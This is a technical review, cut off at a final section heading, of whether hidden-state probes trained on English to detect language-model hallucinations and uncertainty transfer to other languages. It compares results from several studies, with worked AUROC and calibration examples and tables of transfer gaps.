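# Cross-lingual transfer of hidden-state probes for hallucination and uncertainty

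## What a hidden-state probe predicts and how transfer is measured

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model's answer is wrong or uncertain. Researchers build probes to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. Running a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the activations while it answers. Training one requires labelled examples, which are mostly in English. Studies of cross-lingual transfer test whether a probe trained on English answers still works on answers in other languages, such as Hindi or Japanese.

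Published results conflict. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (*Shared Doubt*, 2026) found that probes trained on one language came close, in many settings, to probes trained on the target language. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, 2026) found that English-trained detectors did badly on German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu until the training data included those languages. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (*Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, 2025) also found that accuracy fell when probes were applied to another language, but a linear mapping of the target language's activations onto the source language's removed most of the loss. All three teams studied open-weight models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using either questions with short answers or questions and statements alone.

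Transfer matters in practice because models make more mistakes outside English, where labelled data are also scarcer. Kyriakou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. When Datta and colleagues asked four models for the capitals of places, the models averaged 77% correct in English and about 28% in Bengali. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) points out that most work on detecting hallucinations from internal states has used English, and Datta and colleagues had to translate their own factual questions because they lacked a comparable multilingual set. If a probe trained on English also works in Bengali, a Bengali detector needs little new labelled data; otherwise, every language needs its own set of checked answers.

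### Hidden states and the linear probe

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 36 in Qwen3 8B. Each layer computes an update from the current token and the tokens before it, and adds that update to the vector:

state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + update from layer ℓ

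A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running sum that all the layers add to. Because each layer adds to this sum instead of replacing it, neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, and what one layer adds can still be readable several layers later.

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability p:

p = sigmoid(v·h + b)

Here v is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product v·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps its input z to a value between 0 and 1, so 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. The weights v define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far a state lies along it. A linear probe can therefore rank answers in a second language only if right and wrong answers in that language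 separate along roughly the same direction.

Training adjusts only v and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Each training example pairs a hidden state with a label, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, so it is largest when the probe is confidently wrong. Kyriakou and colleagues put every feature on a common scale before training. They also add a penalty on large weights and count correct answers more heavily because they are rare.

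Researchers must choose which layer and token to probe, and they usually choose the last token of the prompt or of the answer. Some detectors are not linear. Datta and colleagues use a network with a hidden layer of 256 units, and Alansari and colleagues feed summary statistics of hidden states, attention and token probabilities into a three-layer network. These studies provide evidence about transfer, but they do not test whether a single direction in the hidden states works across languages.

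### Four different targets

Papers on "truthfulness", "hallucination", "confidence" and "knowledge boundaries" train probes on four kinds of labels, and this causes much of the confusion in the field.

Some probes use the model's hidden states to classify a given statement as true or false. Xiao and colleagues translated an established English collection of such statements into seven languages. In a close variant, *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer and trains the probe to tell them apart, regardless of what the model itself would have answered.

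A correctness probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right, so its label depends on the model as well as the question. When Datta and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the capital of Irion County, it gave the right town, Mertzon, in English and German, but answered Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. The same question can therefore have different labels in different languages. Correctness can also be predicted before the model generates any tokens, as Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) did in *No Answer Needed*, using the hidden state at the end of the question.

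*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains probes to predict from a single hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to one question vary. The labels come from the model's own samples, so they don't require an answer key.

Finally, a probe can predict whether a question has an answer. Xiao and colleagues had annotators write pairs of questions, one with a false premise ("When did Google release ChatGPT?") and one without ("When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?"). Another of their datasets contains questions about people and things that do not exist.

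These targets often change together. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy on a trivia benchmark rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. But semantic entropy can also be low when the answer is wrong. If a model is asked ten times for the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" every time, its estimated semantic entropy is zero.

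| What the probe predicts | Where the label comes from | Label in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a given statement | A list of known facts | "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | A reference answer or a judge | Wrong |
| Semantic entropy | The model's own repeated answers | Low |
| Answerability | The premise of the question | Answerable |

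A perfect semantic entropy probe would predict low entropy here, so a hallucination detector based on it would fail to flag "Sydney". The method assumes that a model will repeat an answer it has learned, but a model can also repeat a mistake consistently. Conversely, a model whose samples name five different cities may still give the right one in its final answer.

Similarly, a probe can evidently detect from hidden states that a question is unanswerable even when the model answers it. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly handled only 31% of English false-premise questions and fewer than 1% of those in Lao. Yet a probe on the closely related Qwen2.5-7B classified English questions as having true or false premises with 89% accuracy.

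The most important difference for transfer is whether the label still holds after translation. A true statement is still true in Thai, but a model that answers a question correctly in English may get it wrong in Thai. An experiment on given statements therefore changes little besides the language, whereas an experiment on the model's own answers also changes which questions the model gets wrong. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) falls between these two designs because it translates English question-answer pairs into French, Bangla and Amharic and keeps the English labels. This can show whether a detector recognises a false answer in translation, but not whether it would catch the mistakes that a model makes when it answers in Amharic.

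### The transfer experiment, step by step

The standard experiment on correctness uses parallel questions, which are the same in every language, so that a drop in score cannot come from a change of topic. Kyriakou and colleagues used 5,237 questions from MKQA, a general-knowledge set available in 26 languages, and 4,215 from Global-MMLU, a multilingual collection of exam questions. Where no parallel set exists, researchers translate one, which can introduce errors. Alansari and colleagues translated the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, into Arabic and discarded 45 that had become unclear or lost their point. Some of the translation systems that Datta and colleagues tried translated the company name Future Shop literally, as the Hindi for a shop of the future.

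The model then answers each question in each language. The prompts also need to be in the target language, because otherwise models often answer in English.

The next step is to label each answer as correct or incorrect. Datta's team counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, a rule that agreed with human judgement in over 95% of sampled English cases and over 88% of those in other languages. Kyriakou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 models as judges and had two native speakers per language check a sample. The models' labels matched the speakers' on 90% of items overall, but in Japanese the models marked only 62% of the answers that the speakers had accepted as correct. Because label quality varies with language, a reader could mistake labelling errors for a failure of transfer.

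Training uses only source-language examples. With parallel data, the split has to keep all versions of a question on the same side. Otherwise, if a question is in the English training set and its translation is in the Japanese test set, the probe may score well just by recognising the question.

Researchers then test the trained probe on hidden states from the target language. In zero-shot transfer, the probe is trained without labelled examples from that language. Kyriakou and colleagues take even the scaling constants from the source language. Alansari and colleagues rescale each language's features separately, which uses data from the target language but not its labels. This is still zero-shot, but it removes part of the difference between Arabic and English before the features reach the detector.

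Finally, researchers train a second probe on the target language and score both probes on the same target-language test questions. This in-language probe, which some papers call an oracle, shows how well a probe of that design can perform when it doesn't have to transfer between languages.

### AUROC, calibration and the transfer gap

Most of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

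Suppose a probe gives two correct answers the scores 0.9 and 0.5, and three wrong answers the scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counting as half. The correct answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three wrong ones, and the correct answer at 0.5 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the wrong answer at 0.7 had scored 0.45 instead, the AUROC would have been 1. A single answer can matter this much when a class is tiny, which is why *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) leaves out transfer tests with fewer than five examples of either class.

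Accuracy would be misleading here. Llama answers 14% of the Japanese questions correctly, so a detector that marks every answer as wrong would reach 86% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5, no better than chance. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy, but they flipped the premise of each question to get one example of each class, which reduces the problem. Their percentages still cannot be compared with AUROC scores.

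AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Divide all five scores above by ten and it remains 5/6, although the probe now gives its best answer a 9% chance of being right. Calibration is the property that suffers: agreement between the stated probability and the actual rate of correct answers. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by score, takes the difference between average score and share correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its size. With two bins split at 0.5, the original five answers work out as follows:

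- The two answers below 0.5 have an average score of 0.30 and neither is correct, a difference of 0.30.
- The three answers at 0.5 or above have an average score of 0.70 and two are correct, a difference of about 0.03.
- ECE = (2/5 × 0.30) + (3/5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.14.

Dividing by ten gives an ECE of about 0.35. Studies use more answers and more bins, typically ten. A low ECE does not show that a probe works. In tests by Kyriakou and colleagues, a baseline that guessed at random, at the rate of correct answers in the training data, had an average ECE of 0.04 on MKQA with Qwen3 8B, and an AUROC of 0.50.

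If every Hindi hidden state differed from its English counterpart by the same vector, a linear probe's v·h would change by the same amount for every Hindi answer. The answers would stay in the same order, so AUROC would not change, but ECE and accuracy at a fixed cut-off could get much worse. Whether transfer appears to have failed can therefore depend on which measure a paper reports.

A respectable AUROC may also reflect only the difficulty of the questions. In *HARISSA* (2026), a text classifier given only the question text predicted whether the model would answer correctly, with an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of reasoning tasks and 0.53 on medical questions. Hard questions probably tend to stay hard in translation, so a probe could transfer just by detecting difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a right and a wrong answer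 to the same question. The transfer studies above score one answer per question in each language, so they can't make this comparison.

The transfer gap is the in-language probe's score minus the transferred probe's score on the same target-language test set, so a positive gap means the transferred probe did worse. Kyriakou and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their negative values are positive gaps here. The transfer gap differs from the drop relative to English, which Datta and colleagues tabulate for their cross-lingual tests. For example, the English-trained probe on Llama 3.1 8B, read at the last answer token on MKQA, has an AUROC of 0.78 on English and 0.74 on Russian, a drop of 0.04 relative to English. But a probe trained on Russian reaches 0.83 on the same Russian answers, so the transfer gap is 0.09.

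The gap can also be negative. At the last query token, the English-trained probe scores 0.67 on Spanish and the Spanish-trained probe scores 0.60. A small gap may only mean that both probes are poor. On the Japanese questions of Global-MMLU, also at the last query token, the English-trained probe scores 0.62 and the Japanese-trained probe scores 0.64.

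## The view that the signal is shared and a probe carries over

Two earlier findings give reason to expect that English-trained probes will work in other languages. Studies of multilingual models found that hidden states for different languages overlap most in the middle layers, while the layers near the input and output depend more on the language. Studies in English also found directions in hidden-state space that separate true statements from false ones. If a model works out its answers in a region that its languages share, and that region also holds the signal for correctness, a direction learned from English answers should also rank Japanese answers by correctness.

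Kyriakou and colleagues tested this prediction on answers that the models generated themselves, and their results are the best evidence for it.

### The probe and the data

Instead of picking one layer to probe, Kyriakou and colleagues gave every layer a weight, let training set the weights, and averaged the hidden states:

h̄ = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_L h_L

Here h₁ to h_L are the hidden states of one token at layers 1 to L, and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. Their weighted average goes into an ordinary linear probe. For Llama 3.1 8B, training fits 32 layer weights, 4,096 probe weights and a constant. Averaging only makes sense if a given position in the vector means roughly the same thing in different layers, which is plausible because the layers share a residual stream. The layer weights differed less between source languages than between random restarts on one language, and removing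 the middle layers hurt performance most.

The team used English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. French and Spanish are close relatives, Russian adds a second script, and Japanese differs from the others in both family and script. The models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, with Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning mode switched off.

The team filtered MKQA's 10,000 questions to remove yes/no questions, questions without a reference answer, and questions whose answer changes over time, such as who runs Apple. Global-MMLU is multiple-choice, but the team wanted the models to answer in their own words, so it had GPT-4.1 rate how well each question could be answered without the options. The team kept about 30% of the original 14,042 questions. Prompts asked for short answers, often of one to ten words.

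The GPT-4.1 judges were also too strict in other languages, though less so than in Japanese. They accepted 86% of the English answers and 75% of the Russian answers that native speakers had marked correct. This unevenness probably makes transfer look slightly worse than it is, because a probe trained on Japanese labels can learn the judges' biases in Japanese along with the signal for correctness, while a probe trained on English labels can't learn those biases.

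### English-trained probes in five other languages

The paper's main tables use French as the source language, but its appendix gives results for English, the usual source in practice. The table below shows AUROC at the last answer token, with the transfer gap in brackets.

| Target language | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (source) | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
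| French | 0.77 (0.05) | 0.80 (−0.02) | 0.76 (0.06) | 0.74 (0.02) |
| Spanish | 0.79 (0.04) | 0.77 (0.00) | 0.74 (0.07) | 0.74 (0.04) |
| Polish | 0.74 (0.08) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.72 (0.07) | 0.71 (0.05) |
| Russian | 0.70 (0.09) | 0.77 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.09) | 0.73 (0.06) |
| Japanese | 0.78 (0.09) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.64 (0.16) | 0.71 (0.02) |

All 20 transferred scores are well above chance. The gap averages 0.05 and exceeds 0.09 only for Japanese with Llama on MKQA. With Qwen3 on Global-MMLU, the English-trained probe ranked answers in every other language at least as well as it ranked English ones.

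The average gap between in-language probes and probes transferred from English is larger on MKQA (0.08) than on Global-MMLU (0.03), mostly because the in-language probes do better on MKQA. They average 0.82 there and 0.78 on Global-MMLU, while the transferred probes average about 0.74 and 0.75. Something in the MKQA answers evidently helps to predict correctness within a language but does not carry over. Measured from the chance level of 0.5, the English-trained probes kept about three quarters of the in-language probes' advantage on MKQA and about nine tenths on Global-MMLU, so most of the usable signal seems to be shared.

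Individual cells are less reliable than the averages. The MKQA test set has roughly 780 questions per language, and Qwen3 answers only 12% of the Japanese ones correctly, or about 90. With so few correct answers, the sampling error of a single AUROC is around 0.03, so a gap of 0.02 or a negative gap could easily be noise.

Question difficulty is a more serious worry. MKQA contains 3,347 questions about entities, 943 about dates, and smaller numbers of other types. If a model got dates wrong more often, a probe could beat chance in all six languages just by detecting which questions ask for a date.

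The results at the last query token, before the model has generated its answer, give some idea of how much this could matter. English-trained probes averaged 0.66 there across the five target languages, compared with 0.74 at the last answer token, so about two thirds of the advantage over chance was available from the question alone. Some of that may be real knowledge about what the model can answer, and some may be question type or general difficulty. The remaining third depends on the answer, and it also carried over to the other languages.

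### The failure from French to Japanese

The French-trained probe produced both the best and the worst transfer results in the paper. With Qwen3 on MKQA, it scored 0.82 on both French and Spanish. It scored 0.80 on Russian, slightly better than the probe trained on Russian. But on Japanese it scored only 0.64, while the Japanese-trained probe scored 0.87, a transfer gap of 0.23.

The Japanese hidden states clearly contained the signal, since a probe trained and tested on Japanese scored 0.87, the highest in-language score in these tests. But the French-trained probe missed most of it, and testing that probe on French questions would not have revealed the problem.

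It would be natural to blame the distance between French and Japanese, but the other results don't fit that explanation well. These are the MKQA scores on Japanese, again with the transfer gap in brackets:

| Source language | Qwen3 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.64 (0.23) | 0.77 (0.03) |
| English | 0.78 (0.09) | 0.64 (0.16) |

French works as a source language for Llama but fails for Qwen3, and English does the reverse. On Global-MMLU, all four combinations of language and model score between 0.71 and 0.76. Kyriakou and colleagues report that, on average across models and datasets, ranking generally gets worse as linguistic distance increases. But someone using one probe on one model can't rely on that average. The French-trained probe that scored 0.80 on Russian scored 0.70 on English.

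English also has no advantage as a source language. On the four languages that can be compared (Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese), the average gap is 0.06 for English-trained probes and 0.05 for French-trained ones. Some researchers think multilingual models convert every input into something close to English and reason there. If the signal for correctness were in such an English-like space, English-trained probes might transfer better. These results show no sign of that, although two source languages are too few to settle the question.

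### Comparison with simpler confidence measures

A transferred probe also has to compete with measures that need no labelled data in any language. Kyriakou and colleagues compared their French-trained probe with three of these:

- Sequence likelihood is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length.
- P(True) is the probability of the reply "true" when the model is shown its answer and asked whether it is true or false.
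- Verbalized confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives when asked, in the target language, how likely its answer is to be correct.

They also tested the mass-mean probe, which Marks and Tegmark introduced in 2023. It uses the direction from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of correct ones, without further training. The table gives the average AUROC over the five languages other than French.

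| Method | Qwen3, MKQA | Qwen3, Global-MMLU | Llama, MKQA | Llama, Global-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| French-trained probe | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Mass-mean probe | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Sequence likelihood ranks answers better in three of the four columns and in 12 of the 20 tests. The English-trained probe also scores below sequence likelihood in 14 of the 20 tests. The paper says the probe compares favourably with other methods, which is fair mainly for calibration, where sequence likelihood does badly.

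This weakens the practical argument for transfer more than the scientific one. The experiments show that a probe can find a signal for correctness in languages it was not trained on. But someone who only wants to rank Polish answers by reliability could use sequence likelihood without training a probe. The two methods may also use some of the same information, since the hidden state at the end of an answer could partly reflect how probable the answer's tokens were.

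Verbalized confidence beat the transferred probe in three of the 20 tests, by at most 0.03, and P(True) never beat it. With Qwen3 on Spanish MKQA questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.30, which means wrong answers usually got higher scores than correct ones.

The mass-mean probe beat the linear probe only once, on Japanese MKQA answers from Qwen3, where it scored 0.83 and the French-trained linear probe scored 0.64. This could support the shared-signal view, if French answers contain a direction that also works in Japanese and training settled on a different one. However, the mass-mean probe scored only 0.67 on French itself, so its direction may be tracking something other than correctness, such as a type of answer that Qwen3 happens to get right more often in Japanese. On Japanese Global-MMLU questions, the same method scored 0.52, barely above chance.

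### Uncertainty heads across languages

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from longer texts. It presents uncertainty heads, small transformer networks of around 10 million parameters that attach to a language model without changing it. A head scores individual claims, so it can flag one invented award in an otherwise accurate biography.

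To make training data, the researchers had a model write texts such as biographies of fairly well-known people. GPT-4o split each text into single claims and labelled them as supported or unsupported. For the cross-lingual test, they trained a head for Gemma 2 9B Instruct on English biographies only. They tested it on answers to 100 biography questions in each of Russian, Chinese and German.

The reported metric is PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector finds unsupported claims without flagging too many supported ones. Random scores give a PR-AUC equal to the share of claims that are unsupported, not 0.5, and that share varies by language.

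| Method | English | Russian | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Claim conditioned probability (no training) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| SAPLMA (hidden states) | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Lookback lens (attention) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The English-trained head beat the best untrained method in every language, by 0.09 in Russian, 0.10 in Chinese and 0.13 in German. About a third of the Russian claims were unsupported, so the head's score of 0.58 in Russian does not show that it works better there than in English. The results also do not measure a transfer gap, because the comparison includes no heads trained on Russian, Chinese or German.

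The heads don't use hidden states, so they are less relevant to hidden-state probes than they may seem. For each token, a head receives attention weights from every layer, which measure how strongly the model draws on each of the few preceding tokens, and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

Shelmanov and colleagues deliberately left out hidden states. When they trained heads of the same design on different inputs for Mistral 7B, the head using attention and probabilities reached a PR-AUC of 0.64 on English biographies. Adding hidden states lowered this to 0.59, and hidden states alone gave 0.58. Heads that used hidden states started to overfit after one to three passes through the training data. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of information about the subject matter in hidden states, which a head can memorise.

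SAPLMA, a three-layer network, is the only method in the table that relies on hidden states alone. Trained on English, it beat random scores in all three other languages, so some signal in the hidden states carried over. But in Chinese it fell well below claim conditioned probability, which needs no training. Lookback lens, a simple linear model based on ratios of attention weights, did much better than SAPLMA in Chinese and matched the uncertainty head in Russian. SAPLMA differs from the uncertainty heads in its network as well as its inputs, so we can't tell from the table exactly why it did worse. The success of the heads is evidence that some internal signs of hallucination are similar across languages, but it gives little evidence about whether a direction in hidden-state space is similar too.

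Even token probabilities differ between languages. Alansari and colleagues found them systematically lower and more spread out in Arabic than in English, which they attribute to Arabic's complex word forms. A detector fitted to English probabilities therefore got distorted inputs in Arabic, so the team rescaled the probabilities separately for each language.

Ghassabi, Baradaran Kashani and colleagues (2026), in *Gaokerena*, applied uncertainty heads to two 8-billion-parameter Persian medical models. The heads reached AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78 on claims from 50 held-out answers per model. According to the abstract, the heads rely on hidden states, but the methods section describes the same attention and probability inputs that Shelmanov and colleagues used.

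The team trained the heads on Persian claims, so this is not a case of transfer. An earlier version used a Persian translation of the English training data, but the researchers dropped it because translation changed meanings and made it harder to match claims to the right tokens. Their results show that the design works in Persian when Persian labels are available, but they did not test an English-trained head.

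### European and well-resourced languages

Five of the six languages in *Shared Doubt* are European, and all six are well represented in the data that models train on. Kyriakou and colleagues acknowledge this and expect transfer to get worse for languages that are less related to the source, use another script or have less training data. Parallel open-ended questions are scarce, and the few other languages that appear in both of the paper's question sets are not among the least resourced. The test of uncertainty heads added German and Chinese, which provide little evidence about languages with less training data.

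The results for Japanese address part of the objection. Japanese is unrelated to English and uses different scripts, and Qwen3 answered only 12% of the Japanese MKQA questions correctly. The English-trained probe still scored 0.78 on them. A shared alphabet or vocabulary can't explain that score. But Japanese has far more text online than Amharic or Lao, so the result is weak evidence about languages that barely appear in a model's training data.

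Alansari and colleagues also tested transfer beyond European languages, training detectors on English and testing them on Arabic, and vice versa, for six models. Scores fell for every model, by amounts that varied with the model and the direction of transfer. Detectors for the general multilingual models Phi-4-mini and Aya-23-8B transferred better than those for ALLaM and SILMA, which were built for Arabic. In two-dimensional plots of the features, English and Arabic examples were also more mixed together for Phi-4-mini and Aya. We would expect this pattern if transfer depends on how much of its internal space a model shares between languages. However, the evidence comes from only six models and a visual comparison, and the detectors used summary features instead of the hidden states themselves.

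The evidence for transfer is thin for languages with much less data. *MultiHaluDet* reports good detection in Bangla and Amharic, but it tested translated answers rather than ones the model generated itself. The wrong answers in its trivia set originally came from a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

A lack of training data can't fully explain failed transfer either. Datta and colleagues found that English-trained detectors did badly in German, which is closely related to English and has plenty of training data. The English-trained uncertainty head, however, worked in German.

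## The view that probes need labelled data in the target language

The strongest evidence against zero-shot transfer comes from Datta and colleagues. Their detectors worked in German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu after training on labelled answers in those languages, but the same kind of detector trained only on English labels was often close to chance on factual questions. On this view, hidden states contain a usable signal in every language, but a detector needs labelled examples from each language to learn to recognise it.

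### The detectors and the questions

The team tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. Of the five tasks, one asks for the capital of a place, one for the country it lies in, and one for its official language. These three tasks each have about 2,500 questions per language, which the team translated from English with GPT-4o mini. The team checked 600 of the translations and judged about 90% correct. The other two tasks, STEM and humanities, each contain about 2,500 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, which has no Urdu version.

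Each detector is a small network with 256 hidden units that takes its input from the model's last layer as the model generates the first token of its answer. One version uses the output of the self-attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the other uses activations from the fully connected block, which processes each token separately. Each detector is trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, about 500 per factual task.

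These are the results for capitals with the self-attention version, averaged over the four models. The last three columns give AUROC for detectors trained on the target language, on English, and on all five languages together.

| Language | Correct answers | In-language | English-trained | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| German | 64% | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
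| Hindi | 32% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

### Detectors trained and tested in the same language

The models named the correct capital far less often in Urdu than in English, but the Urdu-trained detector was only moderately worse than the English one. On the other factual tasks, detector performance dropped even less. The models named the right country for 78% of places in English and 28% in Bengali, yet the detectors trained in each language both scored 0.83. On the task about official languages, the Urdu detector scored 0.86 and the English one 0.84.

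Datta and colleagues summarise this by dividing the change in task accuracy relative to English by the change in AUROC. For capitals in Urdu, accuracy fell by 51 points and AUROC by 10 (on a scale of 0 to 100), so the ratio is about 5. They report its base-10 logarithm, 0.71.

The ratio overstates how well the detectors hold up, because accuracy on these questions can fall to zero while a useless detector still has an AUROC of 0.5. Measuring AUROC from chance is fairer, and by that measure the detectors' performance still falls less than the models' accuracy. On capitals, the Urdu detector kept about two thirds of the English detector's advantage over chance, while the models kept only a third of their English accuracy.

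On the exam questions, most of this difference disappears. The models answered 66% of English humanities questions correctly and 42% of Bengali ones. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so they kept about 41% of their advantage over guessing. The detectors' scores fell from 0.76 to 0.62, which kept about 46% of their advantage over guessing.

Some of these low scores probably reflect the model more than the detector. Mistral 7B got 23% of the Bengali STEM questions right, slightly below chance, and its Bengali detector scored 0.51. If a model picks letters at random, its hidden states can't show which picks are right.

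Very low accuracy also makes some of the factual scores unreliable. Mistral 7B answered only 5% of the country questions correctly in Bengali and Urdu, which leaves about 25 correct answers in each test set. When the researchers repeated the in-language experiments with 20 random splits, AUROC typically varied by around 0.02, but it varied by 0.066 for Mistral 7B in Bengali.

The team suggests that detection holds up because it is easier than generation. A model writing Urdu has to choose among a huge number of tokens, many of them rare in its training data, while a detector only chooses between "correct" and "hallucinated". In support, the researchers measured entropy, or how spread out the probabilities were. For Mistral 24B on capitals, the entropy of the first answer token rose from 0.33 in English to 1.76 in Urdu, while the entropy of the detectors' outputs changed much less. However,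 low entropy only means that a detector gives definite answers, which can still be wrong, so the AUROC scores are better evidence that the signal survives.

### Detectors trained only on English

The English-trained detector for capitals scored 0.80 on English, 0.62 on German and 0.52 on Urdu. Datta and colleagues' table lists drops relative to the English score of 22% in German, 32% in Hindi, 30% in Bengali and 35% in Urdu. Their main text gives the drops as more than 19%, 29%, 26% and 34%, but the table's percentages match the scores.

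The relative drop of 35% in Urdu understates the loss. A detector that starts at 0.80 reaches chance after a drop of 37.5%, so about 93% of its advantage over chance was gone.

The in-language detectors for capitals also score below 0.80 outside English, so the transfer gaps are smaller than these drops. The next table gives the English-trained detector's average AUROC on each task, with the transfer gap in brackets.

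| Target language | Capitals | Country | Official language | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.62 (0.12) | 0.62 (0.26) | 0.67 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.03) | 0.69 (0.04) |
| Hindi | 0.54 (0.16) | 0.60 (0.18) | 0.54 (0.30) | 0.62 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.06) |
| Bengali | 0.56 (0.15) | 0.62 (0.21) | 0.60 (0.20) | 0.62 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| Urdu | 0.52 (0.18) | 0.56 (0.22) | 0.52 (0.34) | – | – |

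The gap averages 0.21 on the factual tasks and only 0.04 on the exam questions. The gap on the exam questions is close to the 0.03 that Kyriakou and colleagues found for English-trained probes on open-ended questions from the same collection. The two papers' results therefore differ mainly on factual recall, where Kyriakou and colleagues found an average gap of 0.08.

The difference between tasks may come from the token that the detector reads. On the exam questions, the prompts in every language ask the model to begin with A, B, C or D. On the factual tasks, the first token belongs to a name, which in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu is in a different script from English. If an in-language detector partly learns which names tend to be right answers, it will score well in its own language, but what it learned about those names won't transfer. The German results fit this explanation. The gap is smallest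 for capitals, and many towns have the same name in German and English. It is larger for countries and languages, whose names usually differ. The researchers did not test this explanation. Reading the last layer, where states are closest to the model's output words, may also make transfer worse.

Larger models did not solve the problem of transfer across languages. Averaged over the factual tasks and the four target languages, the English-trained detector scored 0.54 for Mistral 7B, 0.59 for Llama 8B, 0.61 for Mistral 24B and 0.60 for Llama 70B.

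For the three smaller models, the team also averaged the self-attention outputs over up to ten answer tokens, which helped only a little. The English-trained detector's mean score on the factual tasks rose from 0.58 to 0.63, but the in-language score also rose, from 0.79 to 0.81.

Labelling errors may account for part of the gap. The team labelled answers by checking whether the reply contained the reference answer. In a sample of Bengali answers about official languages, these labels matched a human's only 78% of the time. In languages other than English, most of the errors came from spelling variants of correct names. A Bengali-trained detector could learn which names the check tends to reject, which would raise its score without making it better at detecting false answers. Labelling errors can't explain much of the 0.34 gap for Urdu on the same task, since the labels matched a human's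 on 96% of the sampled Urdu answers.

Datta and colleagues also computed semantic entropy, which needs no target-language labels, from 20 sampled answers per question. On factual questions, averaged over the four models, it beat the English-trained detector in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and target language, with a mean AUROC of 0.66 against 0.58. Detectors trained on target-language labels averaged 0.79, so labels still gave a large improvement. On the exam questions, the English-trained detector beat semantic entropy in all six combinations.

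### Training on all the languages together

In the third experiment, the researchers trained one detector on the combined training data from all the available languages. The scores rose back almost to the in-language level. On the capitals task, the pooled detector scored 0.72 in German and 0.67 in Urdu, compared with 0.74 and 0.70 for the detectors trained on those languages. Averaged across all five tasks, it scored at most 0.04 below the in-language detector in any target language, and in a few cases it did as well or slightly better.

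This means a developer doesn't need a separate detector for each language, but it is only weak evidence of how many labels each language requires. The researchers conclude that "modest" supervision in the target language is enough to restore performance, but the pooled training set for capitals included all 2,000 Urdu questions used to train the Urdu detector. They did not try using only 50 or 200. They also did not train on four languages and test on the fifth, which would have shown whether more source languages can make up for missing target-language labels.

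The 80/20 split of the questions, which the team describes as random, could also have affected the results. If the team drew it separately for each language, the pooled training data would contain translations of many test questions, and the detector could gain from having seen the same question in German or Hindi. The pooled detector rarely beat the in-language one, so any gain was probably small, but it could have hidden a real loss of performance from pooling.

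### Do correct and wrong answers swap places?

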